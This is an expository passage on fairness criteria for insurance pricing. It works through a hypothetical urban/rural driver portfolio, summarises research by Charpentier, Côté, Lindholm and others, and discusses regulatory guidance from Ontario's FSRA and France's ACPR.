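A hypothetical portfolio shows how these ideas lead to different prices. It has two equally large groups of drivers, and 20% of group 0 and 80% of group 1 live in a city. Expected yearly costs in group 0 are $100 for a rural driver and $200 for an urban one. In group 1 they are $200 and $300. Living in a city therefore adds $100 to the expected cost, and so does belonging to group 1.

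An insurer that ignores S charges each driver the average cost for their location. Since 80% of rural drivers belong to group 0, the rural premium is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 200 = $120. The urban premium is 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 300 = $280. Urban drivers therefore pay $160 more than rural ones, of which $100 is the cost the city adds and $60 is a proxy effect.

Averaging over S with population weights of one half removes it. The premiums become $150 and $250, which differ by exactly $100. But group 0 still pays $170 on average and group 1 pays $230, because more of group 1 lives in cities.

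Expected costs average $120 in group 0 and $280 in group 1. The insurer can equalize average prices at $200 by charging everyone in group 0 $80 more than their expected cost and everyone in group 1 $80 less. Urban drivers then pay $280 in group 0 and $220 in group 1, while rural drivers pay $180 and $120, respectively. A tariff based on location alone can equalize the averages only by charging everyone the same price. With a rural price r and an urban price u, equal averages require 0.8r + 0.2u = 0.2r + 0.8u, so r = u. Any other tariff with equal averages must charge different prices to some drivers who differ only in S.

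Côté, Côté and Charpentier (2025), in *A fair price to pay*, sort pricing methods into five families: best-estimate, unaware, aware, hyperaware and corrective. The table applies the formulas from their later Québec study to the example, but simplifies the corrective premium. Their version uses optimal transport to give both groups the same distribution of premiums, whereas the shift above equalizes only the averages.

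| Premium | How the insurer calculates it | Rural | Urban | Average, group 0 / group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-estimate | E[Y \| X, S] | $100 / $200 | $200 / $300 | $120 / $280 |
| Unaware | E[Y \| X] | $120 | $280 | $152 / $248 |
| Aware | Best estimate averaged over S with population weights | $150 | $250 | $170 / $230 |
| Hyperaware | Average corrective premium among people with the same X | $168 | $232 | $180.80 / $219.20 |
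| Corrective | Best estimate moved to a common level | $180 / $120 | $280 / $220 | $200 / $200 |

Where a cell has two prices, the first applies to group 0. The hyperaware premium again leaves S out of the tariff but uses the proxy effect in the opposite direction, giving all urban drivers a discount because most of them belong to group 1.

On the Québec policies, Côté and colleagues found that the corrective premium cut the distance between the two groups' premium distributions from 117 under the best estimate to 0.9. But it reduced actuarial fairness, as the distance between the groups' loss ratios (claims divided by premiums) rose from 0.04 to 0.60. The hyperaware premium barely improved on the aware one, with a distance between the premium distributions of 49.84 compared with 49.88. At least in that portfolio, an insurer that is not allowed to use S when it sets each price could get little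 closer to parity by using the hyperaware premium.

Côté, Côté and Charpentier (2023) use an example of nurses and mechanics in *Causal Inference and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* to explain the causal interpretation of the aware premium. Almost all the nurses are women and almost all the mechanics are men. The unaware premium is $57.50 for nurses and $232.50 for mechanics, while the aware premium is about $121 and $158, so most of the apparent effect of occupation came from sex. The aware premium equals the cost caused by occupation itself if sex influences both occupation and claims, the two have no hidden common cause, and every combination of sex and occupation occurs in the data. The last condition is only weakly met even in this example, because male nurses account for 5 of the nurses' 100 vehicle-years but their claims carry 47.5% of the weight in the nurses' aware premium.

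Isolating the effect of occupation or location does not make a premium counterfactually fair in the *mutatis mutandis* sense. A rural driver in group 0 pays $150 under the aware premium. If this driver had belonged to group 1, he or she would probably have lived in a city and paid $250.

### Avoiding proxies and equalizing groups are different aims

The aware premium is a version of the "discrimination-free" price that Mathias Lindholm and colleagues proposed in 2022. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) credits them with the first mathematical definition of direct and indirect discrimination. In *What is fair?* (2024), Lindholm, Richman and colleagues argue that avoiding proxy discrimination and achieving demographic parity are separate aims, and that neither implies the other.

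Under their definition, a price avoids proxy discrimination if it is the same in any two portfolios that differ only in how X and S are associated. Such portfolios have the same distribution of X, the same distribution of S, and the same losses for people with any given X and S. If half of each group in the urban–rural example lived in the city, the unaware premiums would change from $120 and $280 to $150 and $250, while the aware premiums would stay at $150 and $250.

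Lindholm and colleagues treat this as a kind of individual fairness, since it concerns how people with the same permitted characteristics should be treated. They deliberately make no causal assumptions, because they think many associations in a portfolio come from the mix of customers an insurer attracts, and some causes of claims, such as a driver's state of mind, will always be missing from the data. Côté and colleagues make causal assumptions, which let them explain what the price means. The two approaches give the same formula when those assumptions hold, so they differ mostly in how they justify it. If the weights come from the insurer's portfolio, both approaches depend on who its customers are. The SCOR Foundation lists a July 2026 paper by Côté, Côté and Charpentier on recovering market-wide fair premiums when the portfolio is a biased sample.

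*What is fair?* uses a health insurance example to show that removing a proxy effect can widen the gap between groups. Costs rise with age, women aged 20 to 40 cost 20 more than their age alone implies, and men of any age cost 10 less. When the men in the portfolio are much older than the women, the men pay more on average. The unaware premium narrows this gap because older policyholders are more likely to be men, so prices at older ages include part of the male discount. The discrimination-free price removes this effect, which makes the difference between the sexes larger than under the unaware premium or the best estimate. It is also less accurate. With an average age gap of ten years, the mean squared error rises from 197 for the unaware premium to 218, and the average price is 39.63 against average claims of 41.25. An insurer would have to raise all its prices by about 4% to cover the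 shortfall.

Parity can also hide a proxy effect. If expected costs for the same two groups of drivers are $160 rural and $100 urban in group 0, and $260 rural and $200 urban in group 1, the unaware premium is $180 for everybody, which satisfies parity. Yet urban driving is $60 cheaper in both groups, and the aware premium would be $210 rural and $150 urban. Under the unaware premium, urban drivers lose their whole discount because most of them belong to the costlier group.

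Lindholm and colleagues add that an insurer usually has to use S to enforce parity, as with the urban drivers who pay $280 or $220. They find it paradoxical to correct proxy discrimination by introducing direct discrimination, meaning a price that depends on S itself. This objection is strong against anyone who proposes parity as a way to correct proxy discrimination, but weaker against someone who wants parity for reasons of solidarity.

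### Whether individuals and groups really conflict

Binns argues that the two principles that seem to conflict in such cases can rest on the same moral concerns. He imagines an employer who adjusts a hiring model so that it stops favouring men. A rejected man then complains that women with very similar qualifications got interviews. The man appeals to consistency, the old rule that like cases deserve like treatment, and the employer appeals to equality between groups. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) quotes Binns's reasoning that if equality aims to remove the effects of luck, it already implies consistency, since people who differ only in luck should fare alike. The apparent conflict comes from unstated assumptions about which differences count as luck and which count as merit.

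In the example of the urban drivers, suppose group 1 lives in cities because landlords elsewhere long refused its members. One could then compare drivers by their rank within their own group, as optimal transport does. The urban driver from group 0 is among the riskiest fifth of that group, while the urban driver from group 1 is typical of group 1. The two are not alike on this measure, so charging them different prices is consistent with individual fairness. If people instead chose freely where to live, location is the natural basis for comparison, and the two should pay the same.

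Binns's argument therefore concerns the choice of d, the measure of similarity that Dwork and colleagues left open. A regulator still cannot combine equal average premiums, equal prices for any two drivers at the same location, and a surcharge for city driving in this portfolio. Lindholm and colleagues, who proved their own incompatibility results, agree with Binns that such conflicts require clearer ideas about justice and about which harms a rule should prevent.

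## Choosing a fairness criterion for insurance prices

Charpentier's 2022 preprint is a survey, and its abstract states no preference among the criteria. He and his co-authors have since recommended that regulators adopt several criteria, each for its own purpose, and openly define the balance between them.

### The letter to Ontario's regulator

In autumn 2024 the Financial Services Regulatory Authority of Ontario (FSRA), which approves the province's motor insurance rates, consulted on draft guidance for judging insurers by a list of "Fair Consumer Outcomes", with three principles against unfair discrimination, unfair bias and proxies. Charpentier, Côté and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback on FSRA's "Proposed Automobile Insurance Rating and Underwriting Supervision Guidance"*, objected that the principles overlapped, because all of them required prices to stay close to risk. Comparing groups'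 loss ratios, for example, tests actuarial fairness by showing whether an insurer profits more from one group than from another. The draft had no principle for solidarity.

FSRA had written that its outcomes "may come into conflict in practice". Charpentier and his three co-authors replied that the outcomes will conflict unless the protected grounds have no link with risk. The impossibility proofs support them, with a small exception for groups that have the same average cost but a different spread of costs. Accurate prices for such groups satisfy weak demographic parity, though not the strong form. The letter also suggests that if a set of principles never conflict, something important is probably missing.

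The authors propose three principles with clearly separate purposes.

| Principle | Purpose | Criterion | Suggested tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence of unjustified discrimination | Actuarial fairness | Predictive parity | Compare actual with actuarially indicated prices in each group; compare loss ratios across 250 random subpopulations |
| Absence of demographic disparities | Solidarity | Weak or strong demographic parity | Compare groups' average premiums, their whole distributions, and the average for the riskiest 5% of each group |
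| Absence of proxies | Causal justification | No proxy effect | Compare actual prices with prices based only on the causal effects of the rating variables |

They would also allow a milder form of parity. A regulator could let certain variables, such as vehicle type and use, affect the price fully, and require similar premiums across groups only among people who are alike on those variables. The result depends heavily on which variables are permitted. If location is one of them, any tariff based on location alone passes, even one with a large proxy effect.

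The wording on proxies is less consistent. The proposed principle would prevent "the use of variables that indirectly target protected groups", but the authors later argue that no variable is a proxy in itself and that the problem is how a model uses it. A territory variable can measure real geographical risk and still add a surcharge for an ethnic community concentrated in one area. The later version is more practical, since a ban on every variable correlated with a protected ground would leave insurers little to price on. *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector* (Chhun, Fliche and Uri, 2026) cites two European Commission examples that make a similar distinction. Insurers may price motor cover on engine size, although men tend to drive more powerful cars, because engine size itself relates to risk, but they may not price it on a driver's height.

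Charpentier and colleagues suggest that regulators make the balance between accuracy and solidarity explicit by requiring a minimum reduction in unfairness relative to the most accurate model, but they don't propose a figure. On the Québec policies, the unaware premium reduced the distance between the two credit groups' premium distributions by 46% relative to the best estimate, the aware premium by 57% and the corrective premium by 99%. A minimum of 50% would therefore have ruled out the unaware premium, which only deletes the credit score.

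Averages for a whole protected group can also hide harm to a smaller group within it. Ontario's debate often centres on credit scores, but the authors note that the concern is usually for people who face systemic barriers, such as ethnic groups with lower average scores, not for everyone with poor credit. They want tests on these subgroups, including people who belong to several protected groups at once.

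### Three pillars and a trilemma

In 2025 Charpentier, Olivier Côté and Marie-Pier Côté turned the three principles into a general framework. Institut Louis Bachelier's *A three-pillar governance framework for fair insurance pricing* (2025), a summary of their working paper, names the pillars as actuarial fairness, solidarity and causality, and gives a weakness for each. Actuarial fairness may reinforce social and economic disparities, solidarity can make the market less efficient, and causality depends on complex assumptions that sometimes cannot be verified. No pillar can dominate without compromising the others. The SCOR Foundation lists a September 2026 paper by Charpentier alone, "Governing Fairness in Insurance Pricing: The Trilemma of Actuarial Adequacy, Solidarity, and Causal Legitimacy".

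In the hypothetical portfolio of urban and rural drivers, group 1 costs more to insure and lives mostly in the city. The example shows how three aims can call for three different tariffs. The typical error below is the root-mean-square difference between drivers' premiums and their expected costs.

| Tariff | Rural / urban price | Typical error | Gap between group averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware | $120 / $280 | $40 | $96 |
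| Aware | $150 / $250 | $50 | $60 |
| Flat | $200 / $200 | $89 | $0 |

Among tariffs that ignore group membership, the unaware one is the most accurate, the aware one charges city drivers a surcharge that exactly matches the cost the city adds, and only the flat one equalizes the groups' average prices. An insurer that may use group membership can keep the $100 difference between urban and rural drivers within each group, so it only has to choose between accurate prices and equal averages.

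### What the criteria cost

The cost of parity depends mostly on how far apart the groups are. If p₀ and p₁ are the groups' shares of the portfolio, the smallest typical error that weak parity allows is

√(p₀p₁) × (difference between the groups' expected costs)

For the urban and rural drivers this comes to $80, or 40% of the average premium. In the motor data with claims of $1,000, where the averages for men and women differ by only $7.40, it comes to about $3.60, or 4%. Both figures assume that the insurer may use group membership to set prices.

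Charpentier, Hu and Ratz aim for strong parity with a Wasserstein barycentre, which is a kind of average of the groups' premium distributions. The method finds a person's rank within their own group, looks up the premiums at that rank in every group, and charges the weighted average. Suppose 40% of customers are women, and the 30th percentile of predicted cost is $300 for women and $340 for men. A man and a woman at that rank would both pay 0.4 × 300 + 0.6 × 340 = $324. No other way of reaching strong parity has a smaller mean squared error. For two groups, the error it adds is

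p₀p₁ ∫₀¹ [F₀⁻¹(u) − F₁⁻¹(u)]² du

where F₀⁻¹(u) and F₁⁻¹(u) are the predicted costs at rank u in each group. For the urban and rural drivers, the typical error is about $84, so equalizing the whole distribution costs little more than equalizing the averages.

Grari, Charpentier and colleagues build the fairness constraint into training instead. A second model, the adversary, is used to detect any dependence between the price and the sensitive attribute, and training penalizes the pricing model for that dependence. The size of the penalty sets the balance between fairness and accuracy. They argue that correcting only the final price can reduce accuracy too much, because insurers usually build separate geographical and vehicle scores beforehand, and these already contain the bias. Their model learns the scores and the price together.

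An average error does not show who pays for a fairness adjustment. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* searches for tariffs that balance accuracy against group, individual and counterfactual fairness, and compares them with a best-estimate model. In one motor dataset, the adjustments made young women, who were the lower risk, pay more than their expected cost, while young men paid less than theirs. Several of the adjusted models reversed the original difference between the two groups. A regulator that wanted only to narrow the gap would need to check for this reversal.

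*Welfare implications of fair and accountable insurance pricing* (2026) studies two French motor insurance datasets with gender as the protected attribute. Imposing price parity removed the price gap between men and women but widened the gap in markups, the difference between what customers pay and what they cost the insurer. Constraints on markups narrowed that gap but reduced profits. *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing* (2026) derives lower bounds on the accuracy an insurer must give up as an anti-discrimination limit tightens, and identifies the strictest limit that still allows prices to match risk perfectly.

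Predictive parity is different, because imposing it can make prices more accurate. *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* found that multicalibration, which makes premiums match average claims at each price level within each group, improved predictive performance. The reason is simple. If π is the original premium and π̃ = E[Y | π, S] is the corrected one, then

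E[(Y − π)²] − E[(Y − π̃)²] = E[(π̃ − π)²]

The right-hand side can't be negative, so the correction never increases the expected error, apart from errors in estimating π̃. However, the corrected price may depend on S. Correcting the unaware tariff for urban and rural drivers would mean charging rural drivers $100 in group 0 and $200 in group 1. An insurer that isn't allowed to use S in its prices can't make that correction.

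### Why one insurer cannot act alone

An insurer that is the only one to choose solidarity faces adverse selection, even if its competitors don't know which group each driver belongs to. If it charges all urban and rural drivers $200, a competitor can offer $150 to rural drivers, who cost $120 on average. The first insurer then keeps only the urban drivers, who cost $280 and pay $200. Charpentier and colleagues conclude that it is unrealistic to expect insurers to pursue solidarity without a regulatory mandate.

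A rule that binds every insurer stops this undercutting, but insurers still have a reason to avoid costlier drivers. At a universal price of $200, each rural driver brings in an expected $80 more than they cost and each urban driver $80 less, so insurers gain by advertising in villages and turning city drivers away. The authors warn that lower premiums for a vulnerable group could cause losses and reduce the cover available to that group. They mention collective risk sharing as a possible route to solidarity. A common fund could compensate insurers that take on costlier drivers, which would remove the reason to avoid them.

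Even if every insurer satisfies parity among its own customers, the market as a whole may not. If one insurer charges everybody $200 and another charges everybody $400, each satisfies parity. But if 80% of group 0 and only 20% of group 1 buy from the cheaper company, group 0 pays $240 on average and group 1 pays $360. Parity within a portfolio doesn't affect which insurer people buy from. The letter therefore asks FSRA to define the population to which fairness applies, such as one company's clients or the whole province. An insurer sees only its own customers, so it would need industry-wide figures from the regulator to aim for market-wide parity.

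It would also need to know who belongs to each group. Ontario's Human Rights Code lists about seventeen protected grounds, while most insurance datasets cover only minority status, through aggregated census data. Insurers could ask customers, predict the attribute, or rely on a third party, and the authors want FSRA to say which method to use. Prediction is risky because models tend to be least reliable for small minorities, whom the tests should protect. Chhun and colleagues explain that European data protection law generally prohibits processing data on ethnic origin or health, with narrow exceptions such as explicit consent. The law treats sex and age as ordinary personal data, so a European insurer can check for price differences between men and women much more easily than between ethnic groups.

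### The case for predictive parity alone

Baumann and Loi think that private insurance needs only one of these criteria, sufficiency (also called predictive parity). They argue, also in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), that insurance is for people who face similar risks and agree to share the costs of bad luck, which Baumann and Loi call chance solidarity. Private insurance does not usually subsidize high-risk people (risk solidarity) or poor people (income solidarity), so fairness in private insurance means treating people with the same risk alike. Baumann and Loi do not think actuarial fairness can serve as a practical test of a personalized pricing model, and they propose sufficiency instead.

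*Measuring the right thing* (2025) recommends reasoning in this order, from the purpose of insurance to a conception of fairness and then to a measure. It also shows how the answer changes with the purpose. In health insurance, where risk solidarity is common, premiums may be fixed regardless of a person's risk. The paper's standard example of chance solidarity is car insurance.

Charpentier and his co-authors accept the link between sufficiency and actuarial fairness, citing Baumann and Loi for it in their letter, but dispute whether sufficiency is enough. It leaves a serious gap in protection against discrimination. An insurer that charged everybody in group 0 $120 and everybody in group 1 $280 would satisfy it, because everyone at each price belongs to the same group and the price equals their average cost. A ban on using S would rule out that tariff. But in this portfolio no tariff based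 on location alone satisfies sufficiency, since group 1 drivers cost $100 more than group 0 drivers in the same place. A regulator that wants both rules may therefore find that no tariff can satisfy them.

The claim that motor insurance involves only chance solidarity is also open to dispute. People can decline most private contracts, but Ontario requires anyone who owns or drives a car to have insurance. In its *Automobile Insurance Rating and Underwriting Guidance*, the regulator FSRA describes driving as necessary to many residents' livelihoods. The case for limiting what high-risk drivers pay is stronger when the law makes people buy insurance.

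### What supervisors have done

Chhun and colleagues wrote their July 2026 discussion paper for the French supervisor, the ACPR, after workshops with banks and insurers, which wanted clearer instructions from the authorities. Like Charpentier, they hold that no metric can satisfy every aim when risks differ between groups, and that firms should make the compromise explicit. They also distinguish a disparity, any systematic difference between groups, from discrimination, which requires a judgement that the difference is unacceptable in its context. They differ from Charpentier mainly in leaving the choice to each institution's management. They offer guidance on metrics and thresholds but say that these decisions cannot be fully standardized. This approach suits a lender or insurer whose products differ from its rivals', but it does not address adverse selection. The paper is a basis for consultation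 and does not state an official ACPR position.

FSRA reached a similar answer in Ontario. Its final guidance keeps the word "may" and adds that insurers must be able to support their decisions. In its published consultation replies, FSRA says that the outcomes have no order of priority, that insurers are responsible for balancing them, and that a separate filing manual will give more detail on fairness. FSRA published the guidance without an effective date. None of its principles requires smaller differences between groups' premiums. The nearest equivalent is an accessibility outcome, under which insurers must balance accurate pricing against people's ability to obtain cover. Insurers must also show that their practices would not reduce access to important coverage if the whole sector adopted them. These requirements partly answer the letter's concern about cover for vulnerable groups, but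 they set no target for prices.

The text keeps some of the tension that the letter identified. FSRA expects protected grounds to have no direct or indirect influence on rates. Read literally, this would rule out any effect of ethnic origin that passes through where people live, which is close to counterfactual fairness in its *mutatis mutandis* sense. Yet FSRA also wants premiums to reflect individual risk closely and names location as one of the main factors. The tests it suggests are less demanding, and include loss ratio tests for bias, and control variable, balancing and premium correlation tests for proxies. If a premium correlation test checks whether premiums correlate with membership of a protected group, it measures weak demographic parity, which can fail when there is no proxy effect and hold when there is one.

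### Who shares the risk

All these criteria take the insured population as given. Charpentier (2026), in *Qui doit partager le risque avec qui ?* ("Who should share risk with whom?"), an essay for the French online journal *La Vie des idées*, argues that someone has to decide who belongs to this group before deciding which differences in risk its members should pay for. Insurance transfers a risk from the customer to the insurer, but it also shares losses among customers who will mostly never meet. The guilds and mutual aid societies that preceded modern insurers often settled membership by trade or locality, and their rules could be moralizing or exclusionary. They also made help depend on more than a benefactor's goodwill.

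Charpentier treats what price is right and whom to insure together as distinct but connected questions. An insurer can change its prices without changing whom it covers, but a high enough price, or a refusal to insure, can push people out of the group. He thinks that as classification becomes more precise, debate about the right price may obscure the question of whom we are still willing to insure together.

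A fairness test that includes only current policyholders can miss people who have lost their cover. If the insurer of urban and rural drivers stops covering cities and charges its remaining customers $120 each, both groups pay the same. The tariff then satisfies strong demographic parity, even though 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 have lost their cover.
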